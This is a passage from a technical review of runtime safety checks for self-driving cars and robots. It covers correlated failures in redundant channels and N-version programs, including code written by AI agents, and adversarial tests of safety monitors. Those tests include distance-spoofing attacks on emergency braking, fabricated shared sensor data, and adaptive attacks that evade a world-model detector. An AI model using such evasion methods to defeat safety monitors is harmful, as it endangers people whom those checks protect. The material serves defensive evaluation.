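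Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a suitable *c* without measuring it, and measuring it would cancel the saving in data. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate that proving a low enough correlation between two subsystems takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Events that should coincide once in 10¹⁰ examples are very unlikely to coincide in a sample of 10⁵, whether or not the correlation is as low as assumed.

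Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes a similar case for two channels. He objects to the usual practice of merging all the sensors into one picture of the road, because mud on a camera or a metal plate that confuses the radar can then spoil the only picture the car has. He proposes one channel that can drive the car with cameras alone and another that uses radar and lidar. If each channel goes 10⁴ hours between safety-relevant failures, he multiplies the two figures to get 10⁸ hours, well above his goal of 10⁷. He argues that a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate 10⁴ hours in a few months.

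Two of his comparisons are wrong. Driving for 10⁷ hours at 30 mph covers 300 million miles, not 30 billion, and 10⁸ hours is 2,000 times his figure for human drivers (50,000 hours between injury crashes), not 10,000 times. The assumption that the channels fail independently matters more than these errors. If the channels share 1% of their failures, they fail together about once in 10⁶ hours, which misses his goal by a factor of ten. If they share 5%, they fail together about once in 200,000 hours, only four times his figure for human drivers. Reaching 10⁷ hours would require a shared fraction below about 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest value in the usual range.

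Two channels also can't produce a majority when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either one reports a danger, it will brake for the false alarms of both. Weast considers false alarms merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But a motorcycle hit a braking Zoox vehicle from behind, which shows that other drivers can't always be relied on to do so.

### What separate sensors still share

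Using different kinds of sensor is a good way to reduce shared errors. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) agrees that different sensing principles reduce common influences on performance, but adds that they cannot eliminate them entirely. At least four remain:

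- **Weather.** Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the mistakes differ, since a camera misses objects while lidar produces ghosts from particles in the air. But engineers will want to filter out those ghosts, and the filter may also remove real objects, as in the snowfall example from Chow and colleagues. Both sensors then miss things.
- **Training data.** If developers train both channels on recordings from the same fleet, both will lack the same rare scenes, such as a pickup truck towed backwards at an angle.
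- **Labels.** Developers may label a scene once and use the labels for every sensor. A rule that leaves out fallen branches, for example, would teach both channels to ignore them.
- **Maps.** In Mobileye's design, the camera system uses a stored map to convert positions in the image into positions on the road. If the radar and lidar channel uses the same map to assign objects to lanes, a map error affects both.

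Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of separately trained neural networks are correlated. If two networks each fail with a small probability *p*, the chance that both fail together is roughly ρ*p* + *p*², where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The correlation therefore has the same role as β. Even with ρ = 0.01, which they call extremely weak, adding a second network reduces the probability of failure by at most a factor of 100.

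The measured correlations were much higher. Pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 when trained on the same images and 0.57 to 0.58 when trained on different ones. For small colour photographs, the figures were 0.73 to 0.74 and 0.65 to 0.66. Changing the network's design or starting weights made almost no difference. Errors coincided almost perfectly on the images the networks were most confident about, so high confidence from both would not have been good evidence that they were right.

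These were simple networks with error rates of about 9% to 34%, far worse than the perception in a working robotaxi, so the values may not carry over. Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digit from different directions. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to allow the savings in test data that independence would. Real cameras and radars differ more than two views of a digit do, so Mobileye's channels could do much better, but Weast gives no measurement of how much.

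### Programs written separately fail together

Software engineers had the same hope decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million more.

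Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently (worked back from the published test statistic). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programmers who had never discussed the task had made the same subtle mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when precision is limited. Programs from different universities also failed together.

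Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result came from one small application. They said it meant that such a system might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method was useless.

A simple model, which Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, explains why this happens even when the teams have no contact. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sums up the idea: some inputs are harder than others, so a program is more likely to fail on them. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is then

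$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of those but never on the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but they actually do so on 1 in 10,000. In driving, a hard input might be a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, who is hard for almost any camera network to detect.

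*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods. The variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, so in theory two versions can fail together less often than independent ones would. This is the best theoretical support for Mobileye's approach, because fog is hard for a camera and fairly easy for radar. But the benefit depends on how difficulty is actually distributed, and the review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that the remaining dependence is hard to assess.

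Programs written by AI can also share errors. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They found 429 tests with coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Agents from several companies made the same geometrical error in all three programming languages, although none of the programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

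Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. If one AI model writes both the planner and the check, the two will therefore probably share some faults, even if they run on different sensors.

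### How a better controller can make the vehicle less safe

The check's miss rate, which the calculation at the start treated as fixed at 1 in 1,000, depends on which mistakes the planner makes, so it can change whenever engineers retrain the planner. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

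The controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error, saved at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The safety monitor stayed the same throughout. It tracked obstacles with conventional software and its own lidar, so it didn't share a sensor with the controller, and it braked if a collision was near.

The 2,400 test scenarios combined 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The basic traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each controller first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the same run with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They define the monitor's coverage as the share of crashes it prevented.

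| Traffic | Measure | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
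| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
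| | Crashes per km with monitor | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

The monitor made every controller safer, and C5 was the safest controller on its own. But with the monitor, the vehicle crashed more often under C5 than under C2 at all four traffic levels. The gap was widest with twice the vehicles, where C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor but 18% more with it.

In that case, C2 alone would crash 690 times per 1,000 km, and the monitor would prevent about 517 of those crashes, leaving 173. C5 alone would crash 510 times, and the monitor would prevent 306, leaving 204. Training removed many crashes that the monitor was already preventing, but added about 31 that it could not prevent. If training had only removed crashes the monitor was already preventing, coverage would have fallen but the vehicle would have stayed just as safe. The vehicle became less safe because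 of the added crashes, which a controller might cause by learning to drive faster or brake later, for example.

An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed the same coverage for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km across the traffic levels. The actual average was 0.174.

The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues say that their numbers don't apply to real vehicles. One training run also can't show how common the effect is, and the experiment ignored crashes that false alarms might cause. The experiment does show that the effect can happen, so engineers who retrain the controller can't keep the old coverage figure and have to test the new controller and the monitor together.

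### Errors that last

Errors can also be correlated over time. Weast asks whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames, and answers that only failures that affect safety should count. The rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a failure affects safety. A detector that loses every pedestrian for a single frame in 60 does little harm, because the next frame corrects the error, but a detector that misses one in 60 pedestrians in every frame would have about the same score per frame.

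At 20 frames per second, an engineer who treats frames as independent would calculate the chance of missing a pedestrian for a whole second as (1/60)²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. For the second detector, the chance is 1 in 60. The pedestrian looks much the same in every frame, so whatever caused the first miss is likely to cause the next.

Gottschalk and colleagues suggest a rough rule that frames are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them and only weakly correlated after 10 metres. A car at 20 m/s would then get between two and twenty roughly independent frames per second. Even that estimate may be too high for a person in dark clothing, who remains hard to see as the car approaches. A score based on detection alone can also miss a lasting error, as it would have in Tempe, where the software kept detecting the woman but mispredicted her path.

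Counting encounters is safer than counting frames. Littlewood and colleagues do this for nuclear protection systems, where one "demand" covers the whole sequence of sensor readings from the start of an incident to its end. For a car, a demand could be one approach to a pedestrian, and the system fails if it doesn't recognize the danger in time to stop. The check's miss rate should use the same unit, because a check that is wrong in one frame can usually still catch the danger in a later one, unless it is wrong for the whole approach.

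How long failures last also affects calculations with two channels. Weast multiplies 10⁴ hours by 10⁴ hours, which makes sense only for estimating how often both channels fail within the same hour. If independent channels fail at rates λ₁ and λ₂ and their failures last *d*₁ and *d*₂ hours, the failures overlap at a rate of about λ₁λ₂(*d*₁ + *d*₂). With Weast's rates of 10⁻⁴ per hour and failures that last one second, they overlap once in 180 billion hours. But a camera knocked out of line may stay that way until somebody notices. If failures in both channels last 30 days, they overlap once in about 69,000 hours, not much better than Weast's figure of 50,000 hours for human drivers, even though the channels share no cause of failure.

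## Testing the check when its inputs are deliberately corrupted

Ordinary test driving gives little evidence about how a check behaves when perception is wrong, because the errors that could make it fail are rare. An attacker may also cause errors that never happen by accident. Engineers therefore insert errors, usually in simulation, and record whether the check still blocks dangerous actions. The result depends heavily on how they set up the test, and some recent studies support weaker conclusions than their summaries suggest.

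### Setting up the test

The engineer first writes down what the attacker can alter, by how much and for how long, and what the attacker knows about the software. The attacker might change the camera image, a radio message from another car, the output of the perception network or the numbers that the check reads. Changing the image tests the network and the check together. Changing the network's output takes less work and is easier to repeat, but it assumes an attacker could fool the network, so the engineer has to base the size of the error on evidence about real attacks.

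The check runs with the same code and thresholds as in the vehicle, and the simulator keeps an uncorrupted record of the real scene. At each step, the engineer can run the check on both the corrupted and the true values, letting only the verdict from the corrupted values affect the vehicle. In the RSS example, the check approves with the wrong speed but refuses with the true one, so the input caused the wrong verdict. If the check approves both times and the car still crashes, the fault lies in the rule or its settings.

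Testers should compare every attack with random noise of the same size. If the noise does as much damage, the system is fragile in general, and dirt or glare may cause the same failure. If only the attack does damage, good results under noise are not evidence that the system is safe against an attacker.

Errors of the same size can have different effects depending on whether they persist. If a tracker averages 20 position readings with independent errors of about 0.5 m, the error falls to about 0.11 m, but if all 20 errors are 0.5 m in the same direction, the average is still off by 0.5 m. A second control, with one randomly chosen offset for the whole run, separates the effect of persistence from the effect of the attacker's choices.

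*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned controllers in radio networks, argues that existing guarantees assume the monitor's error is either zero or random. An attack on the monitor's inputs changes the failure "from a rate into a discontinuity": a monitor with random errors misses a predictable share of dangers, but an attacker can try to make it miss a particular one. Some defences, such as *GUARDIAN*, assume a limit on the attack's strength, and these should also be tested against attacks that exceed it.

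The engineer then scores both the verdict and what really happened. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, recommend measuring how often a check predicts safety and the outcome is unsafe. This requires a log of the predicted risk, the verdict and the outcome for every episode, and they found no public benchmark that provides one. The following invented results come from a test with 200 dangerous plans and 800 safe ones:

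| | Clean input | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plans approved | 2 | 5 | 60 |
| Safe plans blocked | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of dangerous plans approved | 1% | 2.5% | 30% |
| Share of approved plans that were dangerous | 0.25% | 0.65% | 7.9% |

The last row depends on how many dangerous plans the engineer put into the test, so the row above it is better for comparing checks. The engineer can learn whether a blocked plan was dangerous by replaying it in simulation with the check switched off.

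A wrong prediction doesn't always change the plan, and a changed plan doesn't always cause harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between outcomes for the model, the plan, the behaviour and the whole system's operation. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, notes that many studies demonstrate an attack on isolated frames without analysing whether the effect lasts. It adds that a false track leads to a collision or hard braking only if it is close enough to interact with the car.

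*ReasonBreak* (2026) concludes that attacks need to be tested in a closed loop, where the car's actions change what it observes next. Even these tests can mislead, because an attack sometimes hides one failure while causing another. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacked trajectories often stayed smooth while leaving the lane, so a check that tests only acceleration and curvature might approve them. *RACF* (2026) sets a better standard for attacks on a car approaching a stop sign. A trial succeeds only if the car brakes and stops at a safe distance, and late braking counts as a failure.

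Twenty runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Even a precise result applies only to the attacks tested, and it can't be used directly to calculate hourly risk because nobody knows how often attackers will try. Liu and colleagues recommend searching for the poses, layouts and lighting in which an attack works best, instead of averaging over them, and continuing the run after the attack ends, since corrupted data may remain in the system's memory.

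### Emergency braking with a corrupted distance

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, isolated the effect of the check's input unusually well. They connected OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software for more than 300 car models, to a driving simulator and added automatic emergency braking as the check. Earlier research had shown that a pattern on the back of the car ahead can make camera software misjudge the distance. Chen, Xiao and colleagues put errors of similar size directly into the output of OpenPilot's neural network. The error was 10 m when the real distance was between 25 and 80 m, 15 m between 20 and 25 m, and 38 m below 20 m.

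The braking function divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. It starts to brake when this time, in seconds, falls below the car's own speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. At 18 m/s the threshold is 4.7 seconds. If the car ahead is 10 m away and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the true time to collision is 2 seconds, so the function should brake hard. But if the error makes the distance read 48 m, the function calculates 9.6 seconds and doesn't brake.

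Chen, Xiao and colleagues ran the attack with emergency braking off, with braking that used the corrupted distance, and with braking that used correct data from an independent source. They also tested a steering attack and both attacks combined. The table shows the share of accidents that emergency braking alone prevented, in 120 runs per attack. Without any safeguard, every attacked run ended in an accident.

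| Emergency braking | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| On, using the attacked perception data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| On, using independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |

The braking rule was the same in both versions, so the jump from 19% to 100% comes from the data. The two versions differed by only one run in 120 under the steering attack, which left the distance correct. Independent distance data can't help against that attack because the braking function doesn't check whether the car is in its lane.

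The 100% figure depends on the independent source always being right. Not all of the accidents were due to the attack, since OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs with clean data. Ten of those crashes happened when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. The experiment also has no control with random distance errors of the same size.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Under the combined attack, a simulated driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding emergency braking and a limit on the software's commands reduced this to 50–52%. The results suggest that the command limit caused the drop, because the driver and the limit without emergency braking prevented only 38%, and adding emergency braking improved that figure. Chen, Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the drop to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. An engineer who tested each safeguard separately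 would have missed this interference between safeguards.

### How a half-metre shift grows

An error of 38 m would be easy to notice if the car had any other measurement of the distance. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) tested a much smaller error in cars that share processed sensor data by radio. Sharing lets each car detect things its own sensors can't, but it also makes each car rely on the other cars' data.

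The attacker controls one participating car and sends false data that shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle near the victim by at most 0.5 m in each of three frames. The attacker knows the shared perception network but not the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software. The victim's software keeps running normally on the false data.

The error grew at each stage. A shift of 0.5 m per frame produced about 1.4 m of cumulative tracking error, which the prediction software turned into an average error of roughly 3 to 5 m along the predicted path. A rough calculation shows why. A vehicle that appears to move 0.5 m sideways in 0.3 seconds has an apparent sideways speed of 1.7 m/s. If the software extends that motion for two seconds, it puts the vehicle more than 3 m to the side of its real path.

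Zhang and colleagues report a median prediction error of about 3 m from the strongest attack, which was meant to produce a median error of 9 m. They also report average errors above 9 m, but the 3 m median is a better guide to the typical effect.

They count a case as dangerous if the vehicle's predicted path comes within 3 m of the victim, which they consider close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19% to 50% of cases from simulated traffic, depending on the network and the attacker's knowledge, but in only 7% to 11% of cases recorded from real vehicles. Their headline range of 25% to 50% leaves out the real recordings.

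These tests used recorded traffic, so the attacked car couldn't react. Zhang and colleagues then let a simulated car respond to the corrupted data, using a cruise control that slowed for vehicles close ahead. The car had no separate safety check, so the attack only had to make the cruise control's distance test give the wrong result.

- In 12 trials, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to move into the victim's lane. The victim braked unnecessarily in nine of them and slowed by 11.7 km/h on average, a false alarm that could cause a rear-end collision.
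- In ten trials, the attack made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way. In four of them the victim braked late, with the time to collision falling from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. Zhang and colleagues show two collisions of this kind, at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

Some of the attacks failed, for different reasons. In one case, the tracker smoothed the shift away almost entirely. In another, the false vehicle appeared to enter the lane too far ahead for the cruise control to react. In the closed-loop trials, the attacker corrupted only every other frame, and a correct frame in between sometimes restored the obstacle in time. One attack caused an average prediction error of 6.64 m, which would count as a success if scored on prediction error alone, but the predicted path curved away from the victim and the attack did no harm.

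The study did not test random shifts of up to 0.5 m as a control. This gap matters because the attack worked about as well or better against a second prediction program, Trajectron++, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the program's strong response to noisy observations. If they are right, ordinary position errors might also cause unnecessary braking.

Most existing defences look for large inconsistencies between cars. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they detected at most 13% of these multi-frame attacks. Zhang and colleagues' detector compares the cars' data for each important object. It caught 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic, but only about half in the real recordings.

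The detector relies mainly on the attacker making its false data unusually strong to outweigh data from the honest cars. In simulation, it caught only 9% to 15% of single-frame attacks that used data of normal strength, and those attacks still moved the object as intended in 42% to 68% of cases. The high detection rates may therefore not hold against an attacker who knows about the detector.

An attacker may not need access to shared data. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern whose effect changes with the viewing angle, so an object's apparent position moves gradually as the car drives. The error passed through tracking and prediction and led the car to brake hard or abandon overtaking.

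### Noise and delay in a humanoid's safety filters

Safety filters on robots also depend on measured distances. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) tested this dependence with SPARK, a benchmark for humanoid robots. A simulated Unitree G1 had to move its arms to a goal among stationary obstacles while a filter changed any command that might cause a collision.

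Ghosh and colleagues altered the distances between the robot and the obstacles just before each filter received them, without changing the simulated robot or obstacles. In one test they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, presumably in metres. In another they gave the filters distances that were up to ten simulation steps old. They also tested the filters with correct distances in more crowded scenes, which shows how each one performs when only the task is harder.

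| Filter | Noisy distances | Delayed distances | Collision steps with 5, 15 and 30 obstacles, correct distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function (CBF) | Fairly stable | Similar to most others | 0, 35, 106 |
| Potential field method (PFM) | Sharp rise in collisions and arm error, even at low noise | Fewest collisions | 0, 258, 646 |
| Sliding mode algorithm (SMA) | Moderate loss of safety | Similar to most others | 0, 168, 96 |
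| Sublevel safe set (SSS) | Fairly stable | Similar to most others | 0, 164, 136 |
| Safe set algorithm (SSA) | Comparatively safe | Most collisions at the longest delay | 166, 314, 294 |

The potential field method, which pushes the robot away from obstacles with a simulated repulsive force, did worst under noise and best under delay. The safe set algorithm performed well under noise but had the most collisions at the longest delay. An engineer who tested only one kind of error could easily choose the wrong filter. The obstacles in these tests never moved, so the distances became outdated only through the robot's own motion. Delay would probably matter more around people, who also move.

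The study covers only one benchmark task, and Ghosh and colleagues could run only a few repetitions because a full run often took several hours. They count the simulation steps in which the robot touched an obstacle, so one long contact can look worse than several short ones. Some filters repeatedly found no command that met all the constraints and returned "No Solution". A filter needs a fallback when this happens, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure how often it did.

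Although these tests are called adversarial, their errors were not chosen to cause a collision. An attacker would make every obstacle appear too far away. The results are therefore good evidence of how the check handles faulty sensors, but weak evidence of how it handles attacks.

### A planner that scores imagined futures

A world model predicts what will happen after a proposed action, and a planner or safety check can treat that prediction as fact. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sticker corrupts the view of a robot near a glass door. The world model predicts no obstacle for the next three seconds, and the check approves a movement into the door.

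In *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, Chen, Ji and Guo (2026) tested how easily an attacker can corrupt models that predict the near future before a robot arm acts. The attacker knows the model and can change each pixel of the current camera image by up to ε, but can't alter the model or the component that uses its prediction. They argue that a policy that keeps reacting to new observations can correct its course, while a planner, gate or verifier that relies on the predicted future can't.

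The main comparison seems to support this. The reactive policy's success rate fell only from 0.978 to 0.966. In the other system, a planner sampled four actions every five steps, predicted the result of each and carried out the best-scoring one. That system's success rate fell to 0.05 under attack, compared with 0.70 under random noise of the same size.

But the two results come from different models. The reactive policy ran on LingBot-VA with ε = 0.8, and the planner ran on LaDi-WM with ε = 0.01. Chen, Ji and Guo describe the link between imagination and action in LingBot-VA as weak, so the policy may have kept working because it hardly used the imagined future. The policy was not robust to every change of that size, however. At ε between 0.8 and 1.2, random noise reduced its success rate to zero, while a single attack pattern used for all scenes left it at 0.83 to 1.0.

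The planner was tested on one task, with 20 runs per condition. It succeeded once under attack and 14 times under noise, a difference too large to be chance. But it succeeded 11 times with clean images, fewer than under noise, which shows how much a rate from 20 runs can vary.

Chen, Ji and Guo also checked which use of the image caused the failures. They gave the attacked image to the step that scores imagined futures, to the step that produces the executed action, or to both. This test used a stronger attack, with ε = 0.06.

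| Image for scoring | Image for execution | Successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 11 |
| Random noise | Random noise | 8 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0 |
| Attacked | Clean | 12 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0 |

Corrupting only the execution step caused every run to fail, while corrupting only the scoring step did no measurable harm. The failures therefore came through the robot's vision as it acted, not from the planner trusting a false score. Chen, Ji and Guo acknowledge that the scoring layer was "innocent", yet in their conclusion they still present the failure as evidence about planners that trust imagined futures.

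One part of their explanation remains possible. LaDi-WM also uses imagination during the execution step to refine the action. This refinement uses the same image and encoder as the robot's direct vision, so the experiment can't separate the effects of imagination and direct vision. Nobody has repeated the experiment at ε = 0.01, although a weaker attack on the scoring step would probably do no more harm than a stronger one.

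The result doesn't show that scoring is safe from attack in general. All four candidate actions came from the same policy, so even the lowest-ranked one may have been good enough for the task. A wrong score would matter much more in a safety gate that had to distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one.

### What the verifiers and the detector really measured

Chen, Ji and Guo also report that the attack changed a verifier's verdict in 100% of cases. This verifier compares the attacked future with the one the model would have predicted from a clean image, and rejects it if their similarity falls below a threshold. The attack was designed to reduce that similarity, so the result partly follows from the attack's design, as they acknowledge. A robot in use wouldn't have the clean future for comparison. The verifier correctly rejected the corrupted futures, so these were not false-safe verdicts.

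A more independent verifier had to identify which task the imagined future showed. It was always right on clean images and under random noise, but wrong in 12% of cases under attack. Even this result is only indirect evidence about safety, because the verifier was tested on recognizing tasks, not collisions.

Making the model predict a particular false scene was much harder than corrupting its prediction. When the attacker aimed for a different scene, the verifier accepted the false one in none of eight tests. When the target was the same scene with a different instruction, the verifier accepted it in all five tests, compared with one of five under random noise. The second result matters more for a safety gate, because a gripper that just misses a glass and one that knocks it over produce very similar scenes. An attacker might therefore not need a large change to get a dangerous action approved.

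As a defence, Chen, Ji and Guo propose a detector that uses the world model. The model creates an imagined future by starting with noise and removing it in steps. The detector puts that future back through the last few steps and measures how much the model would still change it. A large change suggests that the future doesn't resemble those the model learned from. The method needs no extra training and no clean future to compare against.

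The detector's AUC is the probability that it gives an attacked future a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against an attacker who ignored the detector, the AUC was 0.89 at ε = 0.1 and 1.00 at both ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

The next test used an adaptive attacker, who tries to corrupt the predicted future and fool the detector at the same time. In the table, corruption is one minus the similarity between the attacked and clean futures. Clean futures had an average detector score of 0.369.

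| Weight on fooling the detector | AUC | Corruption | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.279 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.241 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.156 | 0.345 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 0.337 |

The table shows a much milder tradeoff between avoiding detection and keeping the corruption than Chen, Ji and Guo describe. They conclude that the defence holds because the attacker can avoid detection only by giving up the corruption. At a weight of 2, however, the attacker kept 56% of the corruption, while the detector rated the attacked futures as less suspicious than clean ones. The remaining similarity was 0.844, which the verifier that compares futures would reject at a threshold of 0.9 but accept at 0.8. Chen, Ji and Guo used each threshold in a different test.

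An engineer could also flag unusually low scores. But the attacker's score crosses the clean average at a weight between 0.5 and 2, so an attacker could aim for that average and probably keep a corruption between 0.156 and 0.241. The test covered only four tasks and didn't include running the robot on these futures. It is therefore unknown whether the remaining corruption would change a decision, and unproven that the defence holds.

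The detector can also do harm when used as a gate. In a larger test, an attack on such a gate reduced the task success rate by 0.18 to 0.39. Chen, Ji and Guo call this a loss of availability, meaning that the gate kept the robot from doing work it could have done. The gate's AUC was 1.00 in a pilot with three cases but 0.771 with 179 cases, which is a good reason to distrust perfect scores from small tests.

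A detector that examines only the imagined future can also miss a corrupted action. *BadWAM* (2026) describes an attack on similar models that changes the robot's action while keeping the imagined future close to what it would be without the attack. A check would have to compare the action with the imagined future to detect the mismatch.

### Random patches and optimized patches

In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) also attacked systems that rely on imagined futures, but with a small patch in the camera image. They optimized the patch to lower the scores of the futures the system would normally rank highest. For comparison, they used a random patch under the same limits on size and strength. The table shows how much of its usual reward the system lost on eight of the twelve tasks.

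| World model | Task | Loss with random patch | Loss with optimized patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Two-legged walker | 1.9% | 92.4% |
| TD-MPC2 | Running cheetah | 9.3% | 98.4% |
| TD-MPC2 | One-legged hopper | 51.2% | 99.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Walking humanoid | 3.1% | 69.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter, a survival game | −0.1% | 63.2% |
| DreamerV3 | Running dog | −0.3% | 9.8% |
| DreamerV3 | Breakout, an Atari game | 97.1% | 98.8% |
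| DreamerV3 | Seaquest, an Atari game | 97.2% | 97.5% |

On the walker, the random patch had almost no effect but the optimized patch did severe damage, so testing only random patches would have been falsely reassuring. On the two Atari games, the random patch alone did nearly all the damage. Without the random patch as a control, the losses of more than 97% would have looked like the strongest evidence for the attack.

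Duan and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", the share of episodes with a lower reward than their clean counterparts. Rewards vary from one episode to the next, so even a harmless patch would count as successful about half the time. On four DreamerV3 tasks, the random patch had success rates of 44% to 50% with no average loss of reward.

They found that the optimized patch changed how the system ranked its imagined futures, and that removing the part of the optimization aimed at top-ranked futures made the attack nearly stop working. This is reasonable evidence for their explanation, but they never tested the scoring step alone on the patched image. The LaDi-WM experiment showed that an attack can ruin a planner's performance without the scoring step being the cause.

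The explanation is more convincing for TD-MPC2, which compares imagined futures while it acts. DreamerV3 uses them mainly to train a policy, and Wang and colleagues point out that this policy may no longer use the world model once deployed. A patch could then corrupt the policy's output directly, without any ranking of futures.

A planner can also exploit a world model's errors without an attacker, because it searches for the plan with the best predicted result and may pick one that ranks highest only because the prediction is wrong. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. Tests of a check that relies on a world model should therefore include plans that the planner has optimized using that model.

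## Making the check allow for errors in the state estimate

The checks in the previous section treated corrupted values as exact. An engineer can instead give the check an error bound, a stated limit on how far the estimate can lie from the truth. The estimate and its bound define a set of states, any of which might be the real one, and the check approves an action only if it is safe in all of them. For a verifier Ver(*x*, *a*) that receives the estimate $\hat{x}$, with $\bar{X}$ as the set of compatible states, the condition is

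$$\text{Ver}(s, a) = \text{true} \quad \text{for every } s \in \bar{X}$$

If the error bound is correct, the set contains the real state, so the check can't approve anything that its rule would reject with perfect information.

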